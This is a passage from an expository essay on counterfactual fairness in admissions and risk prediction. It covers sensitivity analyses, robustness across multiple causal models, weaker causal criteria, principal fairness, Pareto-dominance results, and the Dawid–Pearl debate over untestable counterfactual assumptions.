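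Limits on the coupling can make the bounds useful again. If the auditor accepts the earlier family of models and has reason to think r is between 0.8 and 1, the applicant's expected score in group 0 is between 62 and 65. Her chance of reaching the cut-off of 60 there is at least 63%, so the flat cut-off was unfair to her in every remaining world. The rule that admits anyone 10 points above their group's mean is fair at r = 1 but unfair at r = 0.8, so the same range of r doesn't settle whether that rule is fair.

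### Hidden causes and faulty data

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a conclusion would change if an assumption failed by a given amount. In an early example, Jerome Cornfield considered whether a hidden cause could explain the association between smoking and lung cancer. An analyst supposes a hidden cause of a certain strength, recalculates the result and repeats this for other strengths. An expert then judges whether a cause strong enough to overturn the conclusion is plausible.

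*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to the law-school data. In its Model A, race influences a student's grade-point average and entrance exam score, and the grade average also influences the exam score. The grade average and exam score have independent additive errors. Model B is the same except that the two errors have a correlation p, as they might if family wealth raised both.

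1. Fit Model A and build a predictor from its errors. The predictor is fair if Model A is true.
2. Choose a value of p, fit Model B to the same records, and compute each student's counterfactual grades and scores under it.
3. Apply the predictor to these counterfactual features, still using Model A to calculate the errors. The average squared change in the prediction is the measure of unfairness.

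Repeating this for many values of p gives a curve. With more than two features, an optimisation algorithm searches for the most damaging set of correlations, none larger than a chosen maximum.

On the law-school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved above zero, grew slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1, where Kilbertus and colleagues suspect numerical problems. Negative correlations increased unfairness less. They found a similar curve in a 2014 survey of National Health Service staff in the United Kingdom, where they predicted health from satisfaction with job, manager and organisation, and treated race as the protected attribute. In both cases, the fair predictor's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one using race and one omitting it. However, they measured the ordinary predictors' unfairness differently, as the squared distance from the fair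 predictor's output, so the comparison does not show how much those predictions would change with a person's race.

If race were independent of the errors and every equation were linear, even a large p would cause no unfairness. Changing a student's race would shift each score by the difference between the groups' averages but leave the errors that Model A calculates unchanged. The unfairness in these experiments must therefore come from curved terms in the equations or from the penalty on large coefficients.

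The analysis also does not vary the coupling. The correlation p links the errors of two different features in one world, whereas r links the values of one feature across two worlds. Every version of Model B carries each person's errors over unchanged between worlds, so a predictor that is robust to changes in p may still be very sensitive to r. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) instead derives bounds on several kinds of effect when hidden causes link the protected attribute itself to the features and the outcome.

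In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) built a more general tool on the response-type method. The auditor draws a graph of how the data may be faulty and sets a limit on the size of the fault. The software then finds the range of values a chosen fairness measure could take. One such measure is the proportion of people for whom the decision depends on their group, which is zero when a predictor is counterfactually fair.

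Their main experiments concern statistical measures and three kinds of fault in the data. The recorded outcome may be a poor proxy, as when reconviction is used as a measure of new crime. The records may omit part of the population, as when a bank knows the repayment history only of people it lent to. Or the organisation's own policies may affect the outcome, as when a bank charges some borrowers a higher interest rate and so makes them more likely to default. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues examined 14 standard fairness datasets and found that every one had at least one of these faults and about 60% had all three.

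Small faults in the data were enough to make many measures uninformative. For a predictor trained on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds, the largest possible violation reached the measure's maximum value when up to 5% of the outcomes could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing. This is less surprising if one group is small, because errors in 5% of all outcomes could affect half the members of a group that makes up a tenth of the population.

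Demographic parity was the most robust measure because it does not use the outcome. Measures that compare outcomes among people with the same prediction were the most fragile. The width of the range also depended heavily on the assumed graph. In a COMPAS example, removing one arrow narrowed the range for the false negative rate to a single value, even though the auditor had no data on the variable at the arrow's start. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues therefore advise starting with few assumptions and adding others later, to see which ones drive the result.

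### Exact fairness in every world

Bounds help describe or repair decisions already made. A school designing a new rule might seek a stronger guarantee by looking for a rule that is fair in every world that fits the data. The admissions example shows what such a rule would require.

Let a person's standing be the number of standard deviations by which they score above their group's mean, so the applicant's is 1.5. Any rule that uses only the score and the group can be written as a function of standing for each group. Let $g_1(v)$ be the decision for a member of group 1 with standing v, and $g_0(v)$ the decision for a member of group 0. At r = 1, a person has the same standing in both groups, so fairness requires $g_1(v) = g_0(v)$. At r = −1, the standing changes sign, so fairness requires $g_1(v) = g_0(-v)$. A rule that is fair in both worlds must satisfy

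$$g_0(v) = g_0(-v),$$

so it can depend only on a person's distance from their group's mean. The school could admit everyone within 10 points of the mean, or everyone further away, but it could not prefer high scores to low ones.

Adding r = 0 rules out even these. A person's standing in one group is then independent of their standing in the other, so the applicant could have had any score in group 0. Her decision is certain to stay the same only if $g_0$ gives that decision at practically every standing. The same applies to every other applicant, so everyone must receive the same decision. Any single value of r strictly between −1 and 1 has this consequence, because it also leaves every score in the other group possible.

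Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, argue that each additional model generates its own counterfactuals and so adds constraints on the predictor, until only constant predictors satisfy them all. If one model's counterfactuals can take any value, as they can with normally distributed noise, two models may be enough.

This result applies to predictors computed from recorded features. A predictor that used the background variable V directly would be fair in every world of the admissions family by Lemma 1, since group membership does not influence V. But at r = 0 the school can calculate V only for members of group 1, because scores in group 0 depend on the other background variable, W. Suppose the school uses software that estimates V from a person's group and score. It would return 1.5 for the applicant, but if she had belonged to group 0, it would have returned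 the average, 0, whatever she scored. The software is not fair, because its estimate depends on her group. The same problem can arise for any Level 2 predictor, which has to estimate background variables from features.

### Approximate fairness in a list of worlds

Russell and colleagues therefore relax the criterion with two tolerances. Let f(x, a) be the prediction for a person with features x in group a. If the model determines counterfactual features exactly, the prediction may change by at most ε when the person's group changes:

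$$\left|f(x_{A \leftarrow a}, a) - f(x_{A \leftarrow a'}, a')\right| \le \epsilon.$$

If the counterfactual features are uncertain, this inequality must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Setting both tolerances to zero gives the stricter version of the original criterion.

To find a predictor, they minimise its average error plus a penalty for unfairness in each of m models:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i, a_i), y_i) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{a' \ne a_i} \mu_j(f, x_i, a_i, a').$$

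Here ℓ measures the prediction error for person i, and $\mu_j$ is how far the change in prediction exceeds ε when model j changes the person's group, or zero if the change stays within ε. For uncertain counterfactuals, $\mu_j$ is an average over samples. λ sets the weight of fairness relative to accuracy. The algorithm fits every model, generates counterfactual features for everyone in the training data, trains predictors with different values of λ, and keeps the one with the smallest λ that meets the tolerances. In the experiments, Russell and colleagues required the tolerances to hold for 95% of individuals in both models.

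Their law-school experiment used the additive-error and latent-knowledge models from the original study, on Black and White students only. The two models' worlds differ in their couplings as well as their equations, because only the additive model carries a student's whole deviation from the group average into the counterfactual. As ε shrank, prediction error rose from near that of an unconstrained predictor towards that of a constant predictor.

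For COMPAS, the task was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Both models contained two latent variables, juvenile and adult criminality, but only one had arrows to the COMPAS score from the type of crime, the number of prior offences and the juvenile record. With a small δ, logistic regression and a neural network were both clearly more accurate than a constant predictor, and their accuracy approached that of unconstrained predictors as ε grew. The neural network benefited more from a larger δ, though logistic regression caught up when both ε and δ were large. The largest δ, 0.5, is very permissive, since it allows a person's prediction to change by more than ε half of the time.

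Russell and colleagues reject the alternative of giving each model a probability and averaging the models' fair predictors, because the average may be badly unfair to a person in any one of the worlds, or in all of them, and a regulator may want a limit on the worst case. Their own method needs counterfactuals only during training, so the finished predictor works from recorded features and nobody has to infer U for a new applicant.

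Someone still has to supply the models. In the reviews published with the paper at NIPS 2017, one reviewer objected that the method requires a list of fully specified models, with every equation and every distribution of background variables. Russell and colleagues replied that the list could come from experts or from algorithms that infer causal graphs. The reviewer answered that such algorithms rarely find a unique graph and never supply the equations. Another reviewer pointed out that the paper has no rule for weighting the models, and a third wanted tests on many more than two or three worlds.

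The first objection is correct, and it applies especially to couplings, which no graph contains. The choice of list can also largely determine the result. Suppose the school's prediction is c times a person's standing, and the tolerance ε is 0.3. If the list contains only r = 1, any c is acceptable. If it also contains r = −1, the applicant's prediction would change from 1.5c to −1.5c, so c can be at most 0.1. Replacing r = −1 with r = 0.8 and setting δ to 0.1 allows c to be up to about 0.27 for her. How much the school may rely on test scores depends on which worlds it considers plausible, and the records fit all three values of r equally well.

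## Fairness criteria that need weaker assumptions

A school can avoid choosing among counterfactual worlds by using a fairness criterion whose result does not depend on the coupling. Several such criteria exist, but they differ in how much causal knowledge they still require, and most give individuals weaker guarantees.

### Predicting only from what A does not influence

The safest option keeps the original criterion and restricts the predictor's inputs. A Level 1 predictor uses only recorded features that the protected attribute does not influence, so by Lemma 1 it satisfies the criterion under any coupling. As *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) points out, the modeller needs only a causal ordering of the variables, not equations.

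Even the ordering may be partly unknown. Zuo and colleagues start from a graph in which records and background knowledge determine the direction of some arrows but leave other connections undirected. To classify a feature T, their algorithm traces every route without a shortcut by which A might influence T, and notes which neighbour of A each route passes through first.

- If there is no such route, T is definitely not a descendant of A.
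- If A is known to influence one of those neighbours, T is definitely a descendant.
- If two of those neighbours have no connection to each other, T is also definitely a descendant.
- Otherwise, T is a possible descendant.

To illustrate the third rule, suppose the protected attribute is disability, which has undirected connections to exercise and to working hours. Exercise and working hours both influence income and are not connected to each other. If both influenced disability, they would be two unconnected causes of the same variable, a pattern that would be detectable in the data. Since the data do not show this pattern, disability must influence at least one of them, and through it income.

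A cautious modeller uses only the definite non-descendants of A. Adding possible descendants may improve accuracy but could make the predictor unfair. If nothing in the graph influences A, every connection at A must point away from it, so every other variable is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant. This explains Zuo and colleagues' finding that the modeller can do as well in this case as with the full graph.

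This restriction may leave few useful features. Kusner and colleagues found none in the law-school data. In Wu and colleagues' test on the Adult census records, a predictor restricted in this way was about 10 percentage points less accurate than ordinary regression.

### Equal averages under intervention

A weaker criterion lets the predictor use any feature and requires only that the average decision under intervention, $E[\hat{Y} \mid do(A = a)]$, be the same for every value $a$. This average does not depend on the coupling, and an analyst can calculate it from the records if the causal graph is right and there are no hidden common causes.

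Intervening on race itself is hard to imagine, so Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, proposed intervening on a proxy instead. A proxy is a descendant of A that the modeller considers an unacceptable basis for decisions, such as a name or a neighbourhood. If N is the proxy, the predictor must satisfy

$$P(\hat{Y} = y \mid do(N = n)) = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid do(N = n'))$$

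for every pair of values. Influences of A that bypass the proxy are allowed. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment tested this condition with names as the proxy, and employers failed it by 3.2 percentage points. If the proxy influences none of the other features, a modeller can satisfy the condition by leaving the proxy out. That may not work for a neighbourhood, which can also influence the school a person attends.

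Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) warn in *Capuchin* that equality of this kind can miss discrimination against whole groups. Suppose half of all applicants apply to each of two departments, half of the applicants to each are qualified, and neither choice of department nor qualification depends on sex. One department admits only qualified men and the other only qualified women. The overall admission rate is 25% whether everyone's sex is set to male or to female. Yet in each department, one sex has a 50% chance of admission and the other has none.

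Salimi and colleagues' alternative, justifiable fairness, takes such features into account. The user labels a feature admissible if A is allowed to influence the outcome through it and inadmissible otherwise, but does not have to supply a causal graph. Their software then edits the training data so that, among people with the same admissible features, the outcome is independent of the inadmissible ones. They prove that any reasonable algorithm trained on the edited data will be justifiably fair.

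In Salimi and colleagues' admissions example, the office hides applicants' sex but considers their hobbies, which sex may influence. They treat choice of department as admissible, but not hobbies. If a department had admitted 60 of 100 chess players and 30 of 100 dancers, the software would add and remove records until the two admission rates were equal. Finding the smallest set of edits is computationally hard, so they convert the task into standard problems for which good solvers exist. On the Adult data, their most flexible version removed almost half of the discrimination they measured and lowered accuracy by only 1%.

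Labelling a variable admissible or inadmissible is still a moral judgement. Two users can disagree about whether choice of department is admissible, but they can argue about it without knowing any structural equations.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

An auditor may want to know whether a gap between groups exists and how it arises. Plečko and Bareinboim divide the gap into parts and relate them to American and European law. A direct effect of the protected attribute A on a decision corresponds to disparate treatment, which is the use of the attribute itself. Influences through other variables fall under disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms a group and an organisation may defend the practice as a business necessity.

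Their standard fairness model requires only a rough causal graph. The analyst sorts the recorded variables into the protected attribute A, confounders Z, mediators W and the outcome Y. Mediators are variables through which A influences Y. Confounders are associated with A and influence the mediators and the outcome, but A does not influence them. The analyst need not know how the variables within Z or within W affect each other. The model assumes that variables in different sets share no hidden common causes, except those that explain the association between A and Z.

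Under these assumptions, the following quantities are all identifiable from records. For a change from group 0 to group 1, they are:

- The total variation, the gap visible in the records, is P(y | A = 1) − P(y | A = 0).
- The total effect is the difference that intervening on A would make.
- The spurious effect is the total variation minus the total effect.
- The direct effect is the difference made by changing A while leaving W as it would have been in group 0.
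- The indirect effect is the difference made by leaving A at 0 while changing W to what it would have been in group 1.

The formula for the direct effect is

$$\sum_{z,w} \big[P(y \mid A=1, z, w) - P(y \mid A=0, z, w)\big]\,P(w \mid A=0, z)\,P(z).$$

The formula for the natural direct effect compares members of the two groups who have the same confounders and mediators, then averages the differences, weighting them by how common the mediator values are in group 0. The formula for the total effect is similar but leaves out the mediators. By Proposition 4, analysts generally cannot calculate these effects for people with the same value of a mediator, such as a test score, which is the case the law-school applicant asks about.

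Dividing the total effect into direct and indirect effects can reveal unequal treatment even when the total is zero. The admissions rule that sets the cut-off 10 points above each group's mean is an example, with the decision as the outcome and the score as the mediator. The rule admits about 16% of each group, so its total effect is zero. Applying group 1's cut-off of 50 to group 0's scores raises admissions to 50%, a direct effect of 34 percentage points. Replacing group 0's scores with group 1's then brings the rate back to 16%. The school therefore treats the groups very differently, in a way that exactly offsets their difference in scores. These figures do not depend on r, the correlation between a person's scores in the two groups.

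The size of each effect depends on which change is made first. Keeping group 0's cut-off of 60 and changing only the scores lowers admissions from 16% to 2%, an indirect effect of −14 points. The direct and indirect effects then add up to 20 points, although the total effect is zero. The two are guaranteed to add up to the total effect only in linear models. In other models, the analyst has to measure one of them from the opposite starting point to guarantee this.

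Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that forcing the total variation to zero during training almost never gives a predictor acceptable values for the separate effects. Their R package, faircause, measures these effects. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) introduces FairMind, a program that automates more of the work. It also mentions a 2025 Python library, CausalFairnessInAction, which considers only aggregated effects. In FairMind, the user names the protected attribute, outcome, confounders and mediators, the program calculates the effects, and a language model explains them in a written report. When Berarducci and colleagues instead gave a language model the raw records of 395 students, it got the total effect wrong.

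They tried FairMind on the Adult data, where it measured how much more likely women were than men to have an income of $50,000 or less. With education as the confounder and weekly working hours as the mediator, the gap was about 19 points, of which the direct effect accounted for about 16. They then ran a second analysis with family relationship and native country as confounders, and with hours and occupation as mediators. The results were:

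| Quantity | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 17.4 |
| Total effect | 0.5 |
| Direct effect | −0.5 |
| Spurious effect | 16.8 |
| Part of the spurious effect due to family relationship | 16.9 |

In the first analysis, most of the gap is a direct effect of sex. In the second, 97% of it is spurious, and Berarducci and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial discrimination.

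That conclusion is weak. The most common relationship category in the Adult data is "husband", which contains almost no women to compare with the men. Sex may also influence a person's family role, which would make relationship a mediator and move its contribution from the spurious effect to the indirect one. The total variation also changed between the analyses, although it should depend only on sex and income. This is probably because FairMind adds a small artificial count to every combination of values, and the second analysis had many more combinations. Identifiability guarantees a single answer once the analyst has sorted the variables, but that answer can be 16 points or nearly zero depending on how they are sorted.

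### What an average can hide

Kusner and colleagues' objection to equal averages applies to all these measures. Suppose a school would admit 500 of its 1,000 applicants if they all belonged to group 0, and the other 500 if they all belonged to group 1. The average effect of group membership would be zero, but belonging to group 0 would help half the applicants and harm the other half.

Looking at subgroups sometimes reveals effects that cancel out overall. Suppose 500 of the applicants come from the north and 500 from the south. If they were all in group 0, the school would admit 450 northerners and 50 southerners. If they were all in group 1, it would admit 50 northerners and 450 southerners. The overall effect is still zero, but moving from group 0 to group 1 changes the admission rate by −80 points for northerners and +80 for southerners. Berarducci and colleagues found a milder version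 of this when they compared races in the Adult data. The total effects for six pairs of races ranged from −12.6 to 9.5 points but averaged 0.6.

Comparing subgroups does not help if people are favoured or harmed according to something nobody recorded, but the records still limit how many people this can affect. If a school admits applicants at the same rate p whichever group they belong to, the decision can depend on the group for at most a share 2p or 2(1 − p) of them, whichever is smaller. This limit is 10% when the admission rate is 5% or 95%. The limit is therefore also 10% overall if features that A does not influence sort the applicants into some with a 95% chance of admission and others with a 5% chance, and these chances are the same in both groups.

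A defender of averages can reply that the accusation of hidden harm is itself untestable. Kusner and colleagues are right that denying that harms and benefits cancel out is a counterfactual claim, but so is saying that they do, and the same records and experiments fit both claims. A critic therefore needs some reason to suspect hidden harm beyond its mere possibility, such as signs that different recruiters have opposite prejudices.

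This reply works for human decision-makers but not for deterministic software, which an auditor can run twice on the same file, as Gao and colleagues did. The reply also doesn't change what fairness means, since it shows only that the critic cannot prove the harm. Someone who suffered that harm could still have been treated unfairly.

### Protecting only people whose outcome A does not affect

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness on Principal Stratum*, keep the individual comparison but apply it to fewer people. They observe that a college should not treat applicants with a leg disability differently, but that a coach selecting runners may reasonably consider the disability. In their view, the difference is whether the attribute affects the outcome of interest. Their criterion, principal counterfactual fairness, therefore requires equal treatment across worlds only for people whose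 own outcome is unaffected by A.

The name comes from principal stratification, a method of classifying people by the outcomes they would have under each of two conditions. If the outcome is graduation, the decision must not depend on A for people who would graduate in both groups or in neither. The criterion places no requirement on decisions about people who would graduate in only one group.

Nobody can observe who is protected, because we see each person's outcome in only one group. If 70% of people would graduate in group 0 and 50% in group 1, the calculation used earlier for the pass–fail test gives a protected share anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on the coupling. Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to know a treatment's effect on patients who would survive with or without it. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) explains that without strong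 untestable restrictions, researchers can only bound this effect, often by assuming that treatment never causes the death of someone who would have survived without it.

Li and colleagues also derive bounds, and they propose a correction that achieves their criterion while changing as few individual decisions as possible. A bound can prove a violation. With the graduation rates above, at most 80% of people have an outcome that depends on A. Suppose a college would admit 90% of people in group 0 but only 5% in group 1. Then at least 85% of people have decisions that depend on A, so at least 5% are protected but still have decisions that depend on A. If the admission rates were 60% and 40%, the rates alone would not prove a violation, because the 20% whose decisions must differ could all be people whose outcomes differ too. Records linking each person's decision to their outcome could narrow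 the bounds.

The criterion is thus easier for a decision-maker to satisfy but no easier for an auditor to check, since the auditor now needs to know about two cross-world relations, one for outcomes and one for decisions. It also protects fewer people than it may seem to. The qualified borrower who will default because a prejudiced employer refused to hire her is one example. Her group affects her outcome, so the bank is allowed to refuse her the loan because of her group. Kusner and colleagues' criterion was meant to prevent this kind of refusal.

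The similarly named principal fairness concerns a different effect, that of the decision on the person. In *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Imai and Jiang (2020) hold that one should not discriminate among people whom the decision would affect similarly. They classify an applicant by whether she would graduate if admitted and whether she would graduate if rejected, perhaps from another university. Only one of these two outcomes can occur, so principal fairness has its own version of the coupling problem.

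### The consequences of using causal criteria as design rules

An auditor who knew every counterfactual might still not want to impose these criteria. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) asked what kind of admissions policy each criterion produces. They considered a college with a limited number of places, whose decision-makers all want more graduates and, to varying degrees, a more diverse class. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy within the same limit that every decision-maker prefers.

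Their main result, Theorem 1, is that policies satisfying certain criteria are strongly Pareto dominated for almost every distribution of applicants. "Almost every" means here that exceptions exist but are negligible among all the mathematical possibilities, similar to "measure zero" in the causal hierarchy theorem.

| Criterion | Requirement for college admissions | Covered by Theorem 1? |
|---|---|---|
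| Counterfactual equalized odds | Equal admission rates across groups among people who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not | Yes |
| Conditional principal fairness | Equal admission rates across groups among people with the same outcomes if admitted and if rejected, and the same chosen features | Yes |
| Path-specific fairness, including counterfactual fairness | The same admission rate if race changed along the chosen paths | Yes, if the rate must stay the same within each of at least two classes of applicants |
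| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, equal shares across groups who would have graduated if admitted | No |

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a narrower result for counterfactual predictive parity. It applies when the target group has a lower average chance of graduating and the chances in both groups follow distributions of a particular shape. The theorem's condition on path-specific fairness excludes the weaker requirement that a rule keep only the whole population's average admission rate unchanged, because that requirement puts all applicants in one class.

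They illustrated the results with a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, in which race influences education, and education influences preparation and test scores. For each of the four criteria, they calculated the best policy that satisfied it. In every case, some other policy produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group. Counterfactual fairness did especially badly, because the only policy that satisfied it was a lottery giving every applicant the same chance.

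The reason is the same one that ruled out useful predictors in the admissions family when r was strictly between −1 and 1. For the applicant with the best chance of admission, fairness requires that chance to equal the average of the chances attached to all the scores she might have had in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. So if she might have had any score there, every member of the other group must have the same maximum chance, and the same argument in reverse extends this to her own group. If the college also recorded age, and race did not influence it, a fair policy could use age but still not test scores, which would make it a Level 1 predictor with a single, nearly useless input.

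The lottery result therefore depends on the coupling. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that it fails if changing race would shift everyone's score by the same constant, because a college could then set group cut-offs that differ by that constant. They think such a rigid relation would be rare. Theorem 1 also excludes this case, because its part on path-specific fairness assumes that a person's features in different worlds are not so exactly related. Under counterfactual fairness, a college that assumes rank preservation can select by test score, while one that assumes a correlation of 0.9 must use a lottery. No applicant data can show which assumption is correct.

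The argument from Pareto dominance also faces a moral objection. The decision-makers in the theorem care about graduates and diversity, but not about fair treatment as such. Someone who thinks that applicants have a right to a decision independent of their race may accept fewer graduates to protect that right, just as courts accept burdensome procedures to protect defendants. The theorem does refute the hope that the criteria require no sacrifice, or that they always benefit the groups they are meant to protect.

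Nilforoshan and colleagues prefer to choose policies by their expected consequences and to count diversity among the goals. This still requires causal knowledge, such as how likely applicants with a certain score are to graduate if admitted. A college could estimate that likelihood by admitting some applicants at random, but no experiment could establish whether the college would have admitted a particular applicant had she belonged to another group.

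## Whether a fairness standard may rest on untestable claims

A college can estimate how its policies affect graduation rates, but the law-school applicant asks what would have happened to her. That question has a single answer only under an assumption that no record or experiment can check. Such assumptions were disputed before counterfactual fairness was proposed. Dawid (2000) attacked their use in statistics in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, which the journal printed with replies from leading researchers.

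### Dawid's objection

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a treatment the patient did not receive. Dawid called talk of such outcomes metaphysical and argued that nobody can check a model's assumptions about them, even though its conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He also invoked what he named Jeffreys's Law, the principle that two models no observation can tell apart should lead to the same inferences. The admissions models violate this principle, since those with r = 1 and r = −1 fit the same data but lead to different conclusions about whether the applicant would have passed the flat cut-off as a member of group 0.

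Dawid also claims that decisions do not need counterfactuals. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) give the example of Juanita, a 55-year-old woman considering the cholesterol drug Lipitor but worried that it causes diabetes. She needs two forecasts: her chance of diabetes if she takes the drug and if she does not. Researchers can estimate these from two different sets of patients. Her choice does not depend on how the two outcomes are coupled in her own case. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, Dawid (2021) accordingly recasts causal inference as "assisted decision-making".

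The argument works if Juanita cares only about how things turn out. Some people also care about how an outcome compares with the alternative. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died, so the doctor's choice can depend on the coupling. Counterfactual fairness expresses a value of this kind, since it compares the decision one person receives in two worlds. Dawid's argument does not refute the value, but it raises the question of whether an institution should adopt a standard when nobody can check whether it has been met.

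The objection also applies to less than Dawid intended. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that he is right about the joint distribution of a person's two outcomes but wrong about the separate distributions, because data can falsify claims about each of those. In the applicant's case, the objection therefore applies only to the model's correlation r.

### Replies from Pearl and Robins

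Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that counterfactuals have as much empirical content as any scientific law. Ohm's law implies that if the current through a resistor had been twice as large, the voltage would have been too. Physicists routinely test the law, even though nobody can pass two different currents through one resistor at the same moment.

Dawid contrasted two questions about aspirin: "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?" and "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?" He considered the second important but untestable, which Pearl called inconsistent. Pearl read the second question as being about the next headache. If aspirin cured a person once, that person should be more likely than average to benefit from it again, and researchers can test this by following people through repeated headaches. This test assumes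 that people's characteristics stay the same, but that assumption is also testable in principle. Pearl argued more generally that if a conclusion has practical consequences, they make its assumptions testable, and if it has none, its dependence on unchecked assumptions is harmless.

The second half of this dilemma does not hold for the applicant. A verdict that the school treated her unfairly could have large consequences, such as a court order to admit her, but nothing that happens afterwards would show whether she would have scored 65 or 35 in the other group. A claim about her upbringing can't be tested on further occasions, as claims about resistors and headaches can.

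Pearl also distinguished two kinds of empiricist. A dogmatic empiricist allows only theories stated in testable terms, while a pragmatic one accepts any theory but requires that the questions put to it be testable. Pearl favours the pragmatic kind and compares Dawid's restrictions to banning division to avoid dividing by zero. He adds that Babylonian astronomers predicted the heavens better than the Greeks did, but the speculative Greeks went on to measure the size of the Earth. This is a good defence of untestable steps towards a testable conclusion. In counterfactual fairness, however, the conclusion itself is often untestable, so the applicant's question seems to fail even the pragmatic empiricist's requirement.

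*What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) adds that only counterfactual analysis can separate testable counterfactuals from untestable ones. It notes that every counterfactual is identifiable in a linear model, so none is metaphysical if one can justify assuming linearity. That assumption is hard to justify for test scores, because the records fit r = 0.9 as well as r = 1.

James Robins and Sander Greenland also replied to Dawid in 2000. They defended counterfactuals but did not tie them to determinism, since a person can have a probability of each outcome under each treatment instead of a fixed outcome. But Robins shares much of Dawid's concern about untestable assumptions. In *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2023), Richardson and Robins keep the notation of potential outcomes but restrict their assumptions to one intervention at a time.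 They criticise the usual assumption that the background variables of different equations are independent. In their view, it is untestable, is much stronger than most purposes require, and lets analysts calculate quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could reveal.

In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees with Dawid that a model should contain only variables that stand for something real and that the world need not be deterministic, but agrees with Pearl that counterfactuals can still have a general meaning. If a model includes every real cause and some chance remains, that chance must be independent across worlds, because any link between worlds would be a cause the model had left out.

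This settles the coupling for a model that meets these conditions. Suppose aptitude accounts for 90% of the variance in scores and works the same way in both groups, and the remaining variance is due only to chance. Then r is 0.9, and the applicant would have had about a 79% chance of reaching 60 in group 0. But someone has to establish that the remaining variance is due only to chance. Beckers acknowledges that this is often very hard in practice, but says people can do it for computer programs and manufacturing processes because they built the system. A school could therefore apply this account to its admissions software, but hardly to the upbringing that produced an applicant's score.

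### Causes of a particular event

Dawid allows an exception that matters for fairness. In 2014, more than three thousand women sued Pfizer in the United States, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio use the case to separate the question of whether Lipitor can cause diabetes from the question of whether it caused diabetes in a particular woman. The court found that Lipitor might be able to cause diabetes at the highest dose, 80 mg, but that the plaintiffs had not established that it did so in either of the two women whose cases the court examined closely.

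Suppose Juanita took Lipitor and developed diabetes. Both facts are known, so there is nothing left to predict, but it is uncertain whether the drug caused the diabetes. Dawid and Musio accept that this question needs counterfactuals. They add that the answer will be partly arbitrary, and that more information about the case can reduce the arbitrariness but generally cannot remove it.

To decide whether an exposure caused a harm, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without it (the "but for" test). *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) applies this test to Anders, who developed heart inflammation after a vaccination. Nobody can observe what would have happened to Anders without the vaccination, so the paper aims to use data on similar people to estimate the probability that it caused the inflammation.

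A court can sometimes reach a verdict without knowing the coupling. Suppose a trial on patients like Juanita found that 10% developed diabetes with the drug and 4% without it. Of every 100 such patients, ten would develop diabetes on the drug, and at most four of those ten would have developed it anyway. The probability that the drug caused Juanita's diabetes is therefore at least 60%, which is enough for a civil court that requires causation to be more likely than not. If 7% had developed diabetes without the drug, the probability could be anything from 30% to 100%, and Juanita would lose because she has the burden of proof.

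A stricter standard can remove the need for cross-world claims. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) considers one reading of American malpractice law, under which a doctor is liable only if it was certain at the time of treatment that the patient would be harmed with the doctor's action and would not be harmed without it. When both outcomes are certain, only one coupling is possible, so separate predictions for the two actions are enough to apply the standard.

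The applicant's complaint that the school rejected her because of her race is also about the cause of a particular event, so it falls under Dawid's exception. But the legal method does little to help her. Unless someone restricts the coupling, the data put no limits on her chance of admission had she belonged to the other group, so whoever has the burden of proof would lose.

### The defenders' case

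Loftus and colleagues concede much to Dawid, writing that even the existence of counterfactuals "can justifiably be treated as a metaphysical concept" and that it is desirable to avoid counterfactual assumptions where possible. They use such assumptions anyway because people commonly understand fairness as something owed to individuals. A model that describes only one world at a time can support claims about group averages, which may hide opposite effects on different people. Any non-trivial claim about how a decision treats an individual needs a cross-world model.

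Loftus and colleagues connect this with a view in ethics that it is unfair for people to fare differently because of factors outside their control. In experiments they cite, most participants favoured redistribution to make outcomes fairer, and the amount they favoured depended on how much control people had over their results. This is evidence that people care about the causes of unequal outcomes, but not that anyone can measure those causes for each person. A society could reduce the influence of race on test scores without knowing what any one student would otherwise have scored.

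Loftus and colleagues also argue that writing down structural equations exposes assumptions to criticism. Someone who adjusts admission rates for choice of department already relies on a causal belief, and critics can dispute that belief more easily once it is explicit. Silva defends the original paper's view of counterfactual models as provisional conjectures, and cites Dawid's exception as agreement that they have genuine uses. Silva also wants more work on ranges of answers instead of single ones.

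Some parts of a model fit the idea of a provisional conjecture better than others. An analyst might assume that knowledge affects grades and test scores in a certain way, and a later study could measure knowledge and prove the assumption wrong. No study is likely to do the same for r, because the remaining uncertainty would disappear only if researchers measured everything that matters. De Lara calls the coupling a choice that analysts should state openly, which is therefore more accurate than calling it a conjecture.

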